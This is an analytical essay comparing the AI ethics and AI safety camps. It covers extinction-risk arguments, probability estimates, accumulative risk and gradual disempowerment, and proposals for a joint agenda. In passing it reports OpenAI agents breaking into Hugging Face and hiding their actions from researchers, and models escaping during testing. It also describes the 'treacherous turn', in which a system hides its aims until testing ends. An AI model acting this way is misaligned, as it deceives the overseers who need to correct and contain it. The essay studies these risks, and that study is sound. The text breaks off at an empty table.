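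Yudkowsky argues that AI companies get only one attempt, even though they fail often and learn from it. He compares their position to that of France behind the Maginot Line, the fortifications it built after the First World War. The French could learn from each skirmish they lost, but they had only one chance to keep the country, and in 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest before the French could use what they were learning.

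A commenter under the essay doubts that this refutes anybody. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others whom Yudkowsky might have in mind accept that there will be a first critical attempt, but they think experiments on weaker systems can teach developers much of what they need to know for it. The disagreement is over how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, which can't be determined from the example of space probes.

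Hinton's recent warnings leave room for this kind of learning. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he says in an interview (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). But on the day it appeared, he joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body that would set containment standards for models able to hack and record when containment fails. Such a record is useful only if people survive some of the failures. Kennedy (2026) reports, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that in November he predicted a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, which the world survived. Society can therefore still learn from experience, provided that it learns from systems too weak to do permanent damage before strong ones arrive.

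### Goals that nobody chose

Häggström gives three premises for the usual account of how superhuman AI could cause irreversible harm. The first is that people can build a machine far better than themselves at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world. The second is that they could do so fairly soon. The third is that, unless they take great care, the machine may develop goals that it puts before human welfare. Häggström supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search and is very unlikely to have found the best possible brain.

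The premise about goals comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and from Nick Bostrom. A system has a goal, in this sense, if it chooses actions by whether they bring about some result. It pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals as steps towards the final ones. Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates both parts of the theory. Its intelligence does not correct its final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and it protects itself and gathers resources, as any machine with a final goal would have reason to do (the instrumental convergence thesis).

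The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values, because a machine could know everything people believe about killing and still not care. This shows that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but it is weaker evidence that the goals will be bad. Häggström adds that only a minuscule fraction of possible values prioritize human welfare, but developers do not pick a system's values at random, so one can infer little from that fraction about how likely they are to fail. He concedes that the theory is not as certain as a mathematical theorem.

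Häggström also complains that AI ethics researchers who dismiss the risk rarely say where the argument goes wrong, though Richards and colleagues did so with their "checkpoints". He guesses that for some, a habit of joking about science fiction turns into a belief, and that others, who see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, have trouble with a danger that would kill everyone alike. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. These guesses, like the charge that executives warn of extinction to sell software, are about motives and don't show how large the risk is.

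Ma (2026) reports a simpler example from Hinton in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. If people told a moderately intelligent system to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, it might conclude that getting rid of people was the best method. A really smart one would realise that people wanted a better world to live in. But Yudkowsky insists that the problem is not a lack of understanding. A confidence trickster understands what the victim wants. Hinton would agree about present systems, which, he says, mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them.

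As evidence, Hinton cites the break-in at Hugging Face. He says OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw as instructed, but also worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide their actions from the researchers. If nobody had asked them to hide anything, they did so as a step towards their assigned goal, which supports the thesis about instrumental goals. The incident does not show a system with a final goal of its own, because OpenAI gave the agents the goal of breaking in.

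### People still choose to build it

Even when an AI system develops goals that nobody chose, people are responsible for the decision to build it. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that laboratories unable to control their models should not ship them. On this view, a takeover by machines would be the result of human negligence.

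The harm that Bostrom describes could happen even if everyone at a company had good intentions, since his engineers only want paperclips. It could happen even if the company also took every precaution it knew of, if nobody knows a precaution that works. Häggström wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan. The danger disappears only if the company decides not to build the machine, or stops in time, so Huang is right that human conduct is a cause, and even a necessary one.

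But his rule comes too late. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, and Ma notes that some later break-ins happened after the company had added safeguards. To be sure of preventing such an escape, a company would have to decide before training a model that might be capable of one.

Those who stress the machine's own goals mostly propose remedies that govern human conduct. MIRI staff helped draft a treaty to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and a treaty binds governments and companies. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models, and compares this to how regulators make sure medicines are safe.

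The argument is still right that good intentions and ordinary care are not enough, because the makers of a superhuman machine also need knowledge that nobody has yet. An honest company can sell a biased risk score to a court, but somebody can discover the bias and the court can stop using the software. People who built a superhuman machine might lose the chance to find a fault and stop using it. Richards and colleagues expect AI's dependence on human labour to give people many chances to intervene, but Häggström points out that a machine without robots could still use humans by persuading or deceiving them. The people deciding whether to keep it running might then be relying on what it had told them.

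### Tests that a machine can recognise

The missing knowledge differs from what an engineer needs to correct a biased product. An auditor can run a risk-scoring program on thousands of past cases and compare its errors for black and white defendants. This is not easy, partly because people disagree about which errors matter most. But the program gives the same score whether or not anybody is auditing it, the auditor can repeat the check after every change, and a bad result in the audit hurts nobody.

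A system with plans of its own could take away these advantages by hiding its aims, as the paperclip machine does. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". Yudkowsky compares the problem to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars. Lending that person ten dollars first would not show whether they are honest, because a sensible thief would return the ten and wait. Developers cannot safely test how a system behaves when it could kill everyone, because the test would require giving it that chance.

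Yudkowsky also denies that careful procedures could make up for the lack of theory. If someone asked an aerospace engineer to design a contagious virus that stops people ageing, the engineer would refuse, because science has no good account of what such a virus would look like. NASA's precautions help only because the agency starts with a design that should work according to known science. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has such a design for a safe superintelligence, and that scientists understand ageing much better than what happens inside a language model.

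The contrast with bias is less clear for today's chatbots than for imagined superhuman systems. Häggström ends his essay with a point that the blogger Scott Alexander made two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Users had already bypassed its safeguards against producing racist slurs or instructions for making methamphetamine. OpenAI could not control its own product, which should bother people who worry about racism as well as people who worry about extinction. Häggström therefore wants the two communities to unite, even though he thinks superhuman AI is a distinct danger. He sees them as natural allies against "accelerationists", whose main fear is that caution and regulation will delay the benefits of AI.

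### What a small probability amounts to

A distinct problem can still be too unlikely to deserve much money. But even a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, if we multiply harm by probability as before. Häggström still believes future generations matter too, but he now prefers not to stress them in public debate, because people who doubt they have duties to the distant future still don't want to be killed within a few years.

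The result is proportional to the probability, and estimates of the probability vary enormously. Constantin reports that Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Five days later, the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) gave his figure for the chance that it "will destroy us" as 1%. Hinton may have been answering different questions. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median figure for "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction" was 5%, and puts Yudkowsky's estimate above 99%. *Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2024), takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

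| Probability of extinction | Origin of the figure | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Upper limit suggested by Price | 800 |
| 1% | Hinton, in Alpañés | 80 million |
| 5% | Median of surveyed researchers, in Shariatmadari | 400 million |
| 10% to 20% | Hinton, in Constantin | 800 million to 1.6 billion |
| 99% | Yudkowsky, in Shariatmadari | 7.92 billion |

The survey's figure also covers outcomes short of extinction, so 400 million is probably too high for that row. A more recent estimate does not fit in the table. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that, if development continues as fast as possible, AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". By takeover he means that AI systems would be in control and nobody could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, though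 he does not say that everyone would.

In a population of eight billion, a harm that is certain to kill 10,000 people has the same expected death toll as a one-in-800,000 chance of extinction. If extinction is more likely than that, its expected toll is higher. But deaths are a poor measure of many harms from human conduct, such as wrongful detention. Anyone deciding where to spend money also needs to know how much it would lower the risk, because a programme that has no effect prevents no deaths, however large the risk. Cutting a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth, to 0.9%, would prevent eight million expected deaths.

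### Whether to multiply a guess

Huang rejects the first step of the calculation, calling Hinton's figure "not grounded on science". In *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), he also describes predictions of doom as hurtful. His objection to the number deserves an answer because aviation's accident rate comes from millions of flights, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. A figure of 10% may reflect only how worried somebody is, yet multiplying it by eight billion makes it look like a measurement.

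A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows how much room their argument leaves for guesswork. The reviewer thinks their thesis depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI (give it goals that match what people want), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Suppose a reader estimates the chance that each question turns out badly, given that the others do, and assumes a takeover would kill everyone. Chances of 10% each give a combined probability of 0.1%, or eight million expected deaths, while chances of 90% each give about 73%, or 5.8 billion. Someone with no good basis for choosing between 10% and 90% could defend any result in that range. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* is harsher, dismissing the book's case as "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

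Hinton replies that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He says nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. That is true, but the example still depends on the 10% figure.

Price's reply doesn't depend on an exact figure. His title is a slogan for a rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the burden of proof depends on which error would be worse. Price concludes that the burden falls on those who would set aside the risk of extinction.

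Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about one in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Price argues that people who manage risks often have to use rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. He calls *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against talk of doomsday "little short of reckless" because, in his view, its editors dismissed leading scientists while having no comparable expertise on their side.

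The comparison favors the AI forecasters because, as Price concedes, Boisjoly's team had designed the system whose failure they predicted. Price's rule might also be too broad. If a large enough harm deserves attention however improbable it is, anyone can block anything by imagining a bigger catastrophe, a difficulty philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny anyway. But critics such as Huang reject those probabilities. Expertise is a better filter, although Price admits that there are major figures on both sides.

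The rule justifies investigating the risk, because an investigation costs very little compared with the catastrophe it might prevent. But it doesn't determine what share of a budget the risk should get, and it gives no reason to study the risk separately. Price himself recommends a "joined-up approach" to present and future risks, because he thinks specialisation could waste limited time and money.

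### The word "safety"

A separate agenda would also need a name. Häggström uses "AI safety" in its narrow sense, for work on existential risk. This definition appeals to people who fear the worst outcome because a broader one can obscure how much work goes into preventing it. For example, a company might announce that 100 of its staff work on safety when 90 filter offensive content and ten study whether its next model could escape control. Both jobs are useful, but an outsider couldn't tell from the total how many people do each.

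This worry about dilution mirrors the distraction hypothesis, since in both cases people fear that a neighbouring concern will take attention or resources from their own. Häggström expected each camp to tell the other to step back, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he talks to almost never resent ethics researchers' work. He gives no evidence that a broad definition has reduced work on extinction, and the company in the example could solve its problem by publishing two numbers instead of one.

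A narrow definition could also leave out incidents that safety researchers need to study. The break-in at Hugging Face threatened nobody's survival, so under a strict reading it might not count as a safety failure. But if the worst failure would leave no chance to try again, researchers have to learn from smaller ones like this.

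## The case for a single agenda

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak openly about the danger from AI. He then told CNN that his concerns "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites the remark as an example of the common habit of sorting AI risks into two kinds and seldom asking whether one could lead to the other.

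Several writers had objected to separating the two concerns before the public quarrels of 2023. There are three arguments for a single agenda. First, both kinds of harm may have the same cause, so removing it would address both. Second, present harms may add up to a catastrophe, in which case there is no clear line between the two. Third, people may be able to support the same measures for different reasons, which would be worth doing even if the harms had nothing else in common.

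### A common cause

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division into two camps "a mistake". They argued that the research directions, policies and collaborations people choose now could greatly affect what happens once AI is far more capable. They also thought people working on privacy or bias could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. These arguments give the camps a reason to read each other's work, but they do not show that the same forces produce both kinds of harm.

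Rivalry may be one such force. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that a race to develop AI, and even talk of a race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance. A company that fears being overtaken may skip checks that delay a launch, including both the audit that would show its hiring tool rejecting qualified women and the test that would show whether its newest model can break out of a closed network. Secrecy also makes both kinds of problem harder to catch. Defendants struggle to contest a risk score if its maker hides how it works, and outsiders cannot judge whether a model is controllable if the laboratory hides its test results.

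The most political version of the argument traces nearly all harm from AI to the power of a few companies to make decisions for everyone without anyone's consent. If AI systems only mimic patterns in their training data, the companies gain money and influence by promising superintelligence, and the promise draws attention away from the damage their faulty products do. If the systems are about to surpass people, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. On this view, campaigners should join forces in either case to slow the companies down, counter the hype and bring decisions about advanced AI under public control.

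But competition and concentrated power call for nearly opposite remedies. If a government breaks up a dominant AI company, it reduces that company's power but adds competitors to the race. Merging the laboratories into a single project ends the race at home but concentrates power further. Curbing companies in one country also would not end the competition between countries.

Some harms can occur without competition or concealment. The pneumonia program that Crawford and Calo described went wrong because of a gap in the hospital's records. The engineers in Bostrom's paperclip example could lose control of their machine without having a rival or hiding any wrongdoing.

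The political version also understates the difference between weak and strong machines. If the worst a product can do is refuse loans unfairly, a regulator can fine the seller, order repairs and let development continue, because the benefits may well exceed the harm. Only a much greater danger would justify stopping the research. Two groups could therefore agree that a company is to blame and still disagree on whether to correct its products or halt its research.

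Problems with the same cause may still need different remedies. A landlord who saves money on maintenance may leave a house with damp walls and a leaking gas pipe, but a gas detector will not find the damp. Similarly, a bias audit cannot replace a search for hidden aims, or the reverse, because the audit tests whether a system is fair and the search tests whether it is deceiving its testers.

Defenders of a single agenda can reply that rules on disclosure, liability and outside inspection could push a company to test for both human misuse and the dangers of superhuman AI. The two kinds of test would still require different skills and tools, so the common-cause argument is a better reason for joint political work than for joint research.

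### Present harms that add up

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of an AI catastrophe "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as the paperclip machine taking over, kills everyone or permanently damages humanity's prospects. She contrasts this with accumulative existential risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Climate change is similar, since each emission seems minor but together they can change the climate irreversibly.

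Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how small harms could combine. A disturbance starts in one place, such as a bug in a widely used model, and spreads to whatever depends on that model. It grows if other systems build on the faulty output, or if its effects return to the source and make the original problem worse. Past a certain threshold, a small further disturbance causes a sudden large change. For example, a government could use AI to watch its citizens and respond to their resistance by watching them more closely, which would further weaken democratic institutions.

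Her scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids, while private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier germs. People who suspect constant surveillance censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

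Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, unstable financial markets collapse, and riots break out. After years of fabricated news, people distrust one another and the authorities, which makes it harder to restore order. AI errors that were minor in normal times now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Civilisation may never recover, even though none of these events requires a superintelligent machine.

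If the scenario is plausible, someone who cares only about existential risk has a reason to work on surveillance and misinformation. But the scenario may stretch the word "existential". Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that today's world is far more connected. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that a local crisis can become global, but societies recovered from it. An existential collapse would have to be permanent, and Kasirzadeh does not explain why the survivors could not rebuild over a century or two.

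She also offers a weaker reading, in which the accumulated risk is catastrophic but not existential. Most of the practical case still holds, because a collapse that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would still be worth a great effort to prevent. However, on this reading, a donor who pays only for work on existential risk could decline to fund surveillance work.

The trigger in the scenario, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the slow build-up accounts for only part of the damage. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely such a catastrophe is, but she says there is no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a decisive one. She answers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms by saying that the real world is this complex, and that regulators should develop ways to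 monitor it and recognise dangerous thresholds.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a shorter version of the argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated systems. They describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, leaving governments unable to coordinate and so unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI. They suspect that forecasters neglect it because long causal chains are harder to model, but admit that this needs empirical research. If they are right, people who protect courts and elections are also preparing for superhuman AI, since a country without courts or elections would struggle to restrain a powerful company.

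Defending present victims this way risks treating harms as important mainly when they contribute to collapse, which would give the lowest priority to those that do not. A wrongly flagged defendant suffers an injustice whether or not it weakens civilisation, and Kasirzadeh concedes that not all social risks have existential implications. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a strictly long-term ethic already has this effect. Racial bias in sentencing may have little effect on the distant future, so people who value all lives equally, including the very many future ones, may ignore it.

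### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that could happen without a blackout or war to trigger it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mainly because these systems have never been able to run without people. If AI can do the work instead, people lose both kinds of influence.

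People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and because the buyers earn money from their own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI replaced most workers, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even autocrats have a reason to educate them and avoid provoking them too far. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and if AI also ran its police and army, it would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

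Culture has had a comparable safeguard. Ideas have needed human followers to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that produce ideas and pass them to one another would remove that safeguard.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these systems would keep each other in check. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, they argue, citizens would come to depend on the state just when it no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion.

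Competition drives each step. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and countries face the same pressure. At first people might be richer than ever while losing their say in how the economy and the state are run. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

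Every AI system in this story could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Making each system obey its owner would therefore not prevent the outcome, and a court looking for someone to blame would find thousands of managers who had each made a reasonable decision. But the story goes beyond today's harms because it requires AI that does most work better or more cheaply than people, so anyone who thinks AI products will never work well has no reason to fear it. It shows that extremely capable machines could still do their damage through ordinary human choices.

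Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues imagine societies sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. They describe feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process. People also act on what they expect to happen. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks expectations about AI could change its course in the same way. The opposition to data centres that Lennard describes is some evidence that people do resist.

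Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and organise. They argue that protest works best against a government that needs its citizens, and that AI could remove that need. Both this argument and Jedlička's objection can be right if the opposition comes early, while employers and governments still depend on people. Resistance is only partly reassuring, though, because Jedlička expects that it could itself cause major social conflict.

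Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest modest remedies, such as measuring AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it.

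These remedies are also very different from those for a sudden takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends managing gradual loss of control mostly "downstream", through how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. Kasirzadeh proposes strict central oversight of superintelligence, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies to monitor particular sectors for accumulating harm. She would place these two different jobs within a single framework.

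| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems that do local damage | Institutions that replace people with AI |
| Final stage | Sudden takeover or extinction | A trigger brings down a weakened society | People can no longer influence the economy or the state |
| Does AI have to surpass people? | Yes | No | Yes, at most kinds of work |
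| Main remedy | Central control of development | Monitoring across many sectors | Limits on AI's role and stronger human institutions |

### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

People can cooperate without accepting these theories. Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, described two factions: "presentists", who want to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want to focus on radically transformative AI. He proposed dividing people instead into "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want it developed for its own sake. Most presentists and futurists who worry about harm would then be allies, and their opponents would be researchers who think others are responsible for the effects of their work.

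Baum suggested three joint activities. The first is to make concern for society normal among AI researchers. He thought it would often be easiest to start with near-term issues such as discrimination and self-driving cars, because researchers already find them important. The habit might last, and "what is now long-term AI may one day become near-term AI." The second is technical research that applies to AI of any kind. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, said in an interview that its problems mattered for both present and future systems. The third is policy. Governments that hire AI experts to deal with today's products will have those experts when stronger systems arrive, and lawmakers can write rules general enough to still apply as the technology changes.

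The new dividing line is less useful today than the activities. Baum's opponents were scientists who pursued knowledge for its own sake, but the most powerful developers are now companies that say they are building AI for the good of humanity. Altman, Amodei and Gebru would all call themselves societalists, even though Gebru thinks Altman's and Amodei's companies do great harm. Sharing that label does little to settle their disagreement over what the companies should be allowed to do.

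Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, looked for agreement on particular policies instead. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed to explain how judges who disagree about principles can still decide a case together. People who make such an agreement settle what to do without settling why. Stix and Maas recommend it when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem cannot wait. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

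Stix and Maas argue that people with different concerns about AI can support the same law, such as a limit on tools that let the authorities shape what citizens see and believe. One person may support the limit because the tools invade privacy today, while another may fear that a future government could use them to impose its values on every later generation. Stix and Maas expect similar agreement on military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse.

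They also draw lessons from the history of other technologies. In 2003, a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of nanotechnology, and the field may have missed a chance to influence policy. In 1975, by contrast, biologists met at Asilomar and set shared standards for recombinant DNA research. Technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These examples suggest that unity helps, but three cases chosen to illustrate a point cannot show how often divided communities succeed or united ones fail.

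Stix and Maas acknowledge that the agreements they propose may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far they extend. An agreement may also end a debate when further discussion would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. The worst result would be agreement on a phrase such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. They therefore want agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme that lists the required tests.

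However, the camps disagree again over specific measures. Suppose both support a law on independent testing, and it passes with money for only one test per product. They must then decide whether to test for discrimination or deception, the question they had agreed to leave open. The method works best for measures that serve both purposes at no extra cost, and worst for dividing a fixed budget.

Loi and colleagues doubt that cooperation can work even that well with people who multiply small probabilities by the huge number of possible future lives. They argue that the two perspectives are at odds because "one framework is designed to override the other". Like Richards and colleagues' criticism of infinite harms, this is a good objection to basing the whole agenda on such a calculation. It is a weaker objection to agreeing on a single measure, since people can vote for it without accepting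 anyone else's ranking. It also does not apply to people such as Häggström, who argues publicly on the basis of people alive today.

### Who sets the terms

By July 2023, Britain had put £100 million into a new AI taskforce, and large companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. That month, in the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate". They argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both present and potential dangers. Such an approach studies an AI system as part of the wider social and technical systems around it, as Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*.

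Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic program. A technical test measures how often its diagnoses are correct. A sociotechnical study also examines whether the hospital has dismissed the doctors who used to catch misdiagnoses, and whether the remaining doctors dare to overrule the program. The same approach applies to a model that might escape control. Engineers would test whether it can be shut down, and others would ask who has the authority to shut it down and how much money the company would lose by doing so.

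A sociotechnical programme would test for both bias and deception, which partly answers the objection that a bias audit cannot detect deception. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, he concluded that deep technical work must be accompanied by an equally solid understanding of incentives and power. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, March 2025) found "significant overlap" in the outcomes that the different groups want. David Krueger and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute co-wrote it, so some people who fear extinction also want this broader programme.

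Others suspect that a shared label would help the stronger side absorb the weaker. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) responds to a speech that Vice President Kamala Harris gave to coincide with Britain's AI Safety Summit, in which she said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including harm to individuals and communities. Brian Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thought this was smart politics but feared that it would narrow governments' solutions to standards and reporting requirements, leaving alone the constant surveillance and the decline of workers' power that make AI profitable.

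Chen takes this precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence seem legitimate. Reformers turned to modernising the police and making procedures fairer, and the number of people in prison later soared. Chen worries that activists who adopt the language of AI safety will likewise end up checking whether companies have completed their audits instead of asking, as they had intended, whether the companies should collect so much data at all.

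He gives no example of an AI campaign that has dropped a demand for this reason, and an analogy with policing cannot show that one will. But the difference in funding makes the worry reasonable, because whoever pays for the staff, the meetings and the first draft of a joint programme has a lot of influence over what it contains.

Some people expect the opposite takeover. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complains that the wider definition confuses the survival of civilisation with the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures. He thinks this benefits advocates of diversity, who he says are "very good at navigating bureaucracies". He and Chen could both be right if one camp gains more influence over research budgets and the other over companies' content rules.

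A broad definition of safety can also bring the demands of AI ethics into policy. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety issue and called for independent audits. Chen could answer that audits are the kind of administrative remedy he had in mind.

The best reply to Chen is that people can cooperate without adopting a single agenda. Stix and Maas do not want the communities to merge, and consider variety generally good for a field. A trade union could join people who fear extinction in supporting a law that makes AI companies report accidents, and continue its own campaign against the monitoring of workers. The union would keep its own aims, but the joint campaign would still take up staff time. If each partner assigns one person to it, an organisation with three policy staff loses a third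 of its capacity, while one with thirty loses a thirtieth.

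## The case that two camps are the wrong division

People who want to merge the two camps and people who want to keep them apart usually agree that there are two. A smaller group of writers thinks this division treats several questions with separate answers as one, such as how soon a harm will occur and how bad it will be, and that people who sort themselves this way misunderstand one another.

### Several questions in one

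The older labels, "near-term" and "long-term", illustrate the problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared how researchers had used them and found that even a single author could switch between meanings. In a 2017 career guide, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. Harm that a very advanced system did today would fit both definitions, and the definitions might also miss harm that today's systems do slowly over fifty years.

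Prunkl and Whittlestone found that the labels combine four questions: how capable the AI system is, when society will feel its effects, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. For example, a researcher could study a plausible but unproven harm that a system somewhat more capable than today's might cause within the next ten years.

Prunkl and Whittlestone think that people often choose their subjects by how certain or how extreme the effects of AI would be. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that "would affect more people and more deeply". The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. The largest possible harms are often the least certain, so people who prioritize extremity tend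 to choose different subjects from people who prioritize certainty. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is a main cause of the split.

People may also join the same camp for different reasons. One researcher may study present systems out of a sense of duty to people alive today, and another because advanced AI seems too far off to predict. Rapid progress in AI would undermine the second reason but not the first.

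In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Etzioni's evidence was about timing, but according to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it already was to work on the danger.

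Two labels also make some subjects easy to overlook. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, such as inequality that becomes irreversible or a gradual change in what people expect to keep private. They put most of their own work in this area, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk belongs there too.

The division into two camps does not identify who or what causes a harm, which a court would want to know first. The cause might be a careless seller, a criminal, a government or a machine pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Sorting concerns by cause is also difficult, because "human conduct" describes who does the harm and "superhuman capability" describes what the machine can do, so one case can fit both.

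### Five cases

A typical AI ethics case involves a present, well-documented harm that people cause with a system of limited ability, and that falls on some groups more than others. A typical AI safety case involves a future, uncertain harm that a superhuman machine causes by itself, and that could affect everyone. The table compares five cases with these profiles. The entries are rough judgements, and severity means the worst plausible result.

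| Case | When? | How capable is the system? | How certain is the harm? | How severe? | Who or what causes it? | Profile it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
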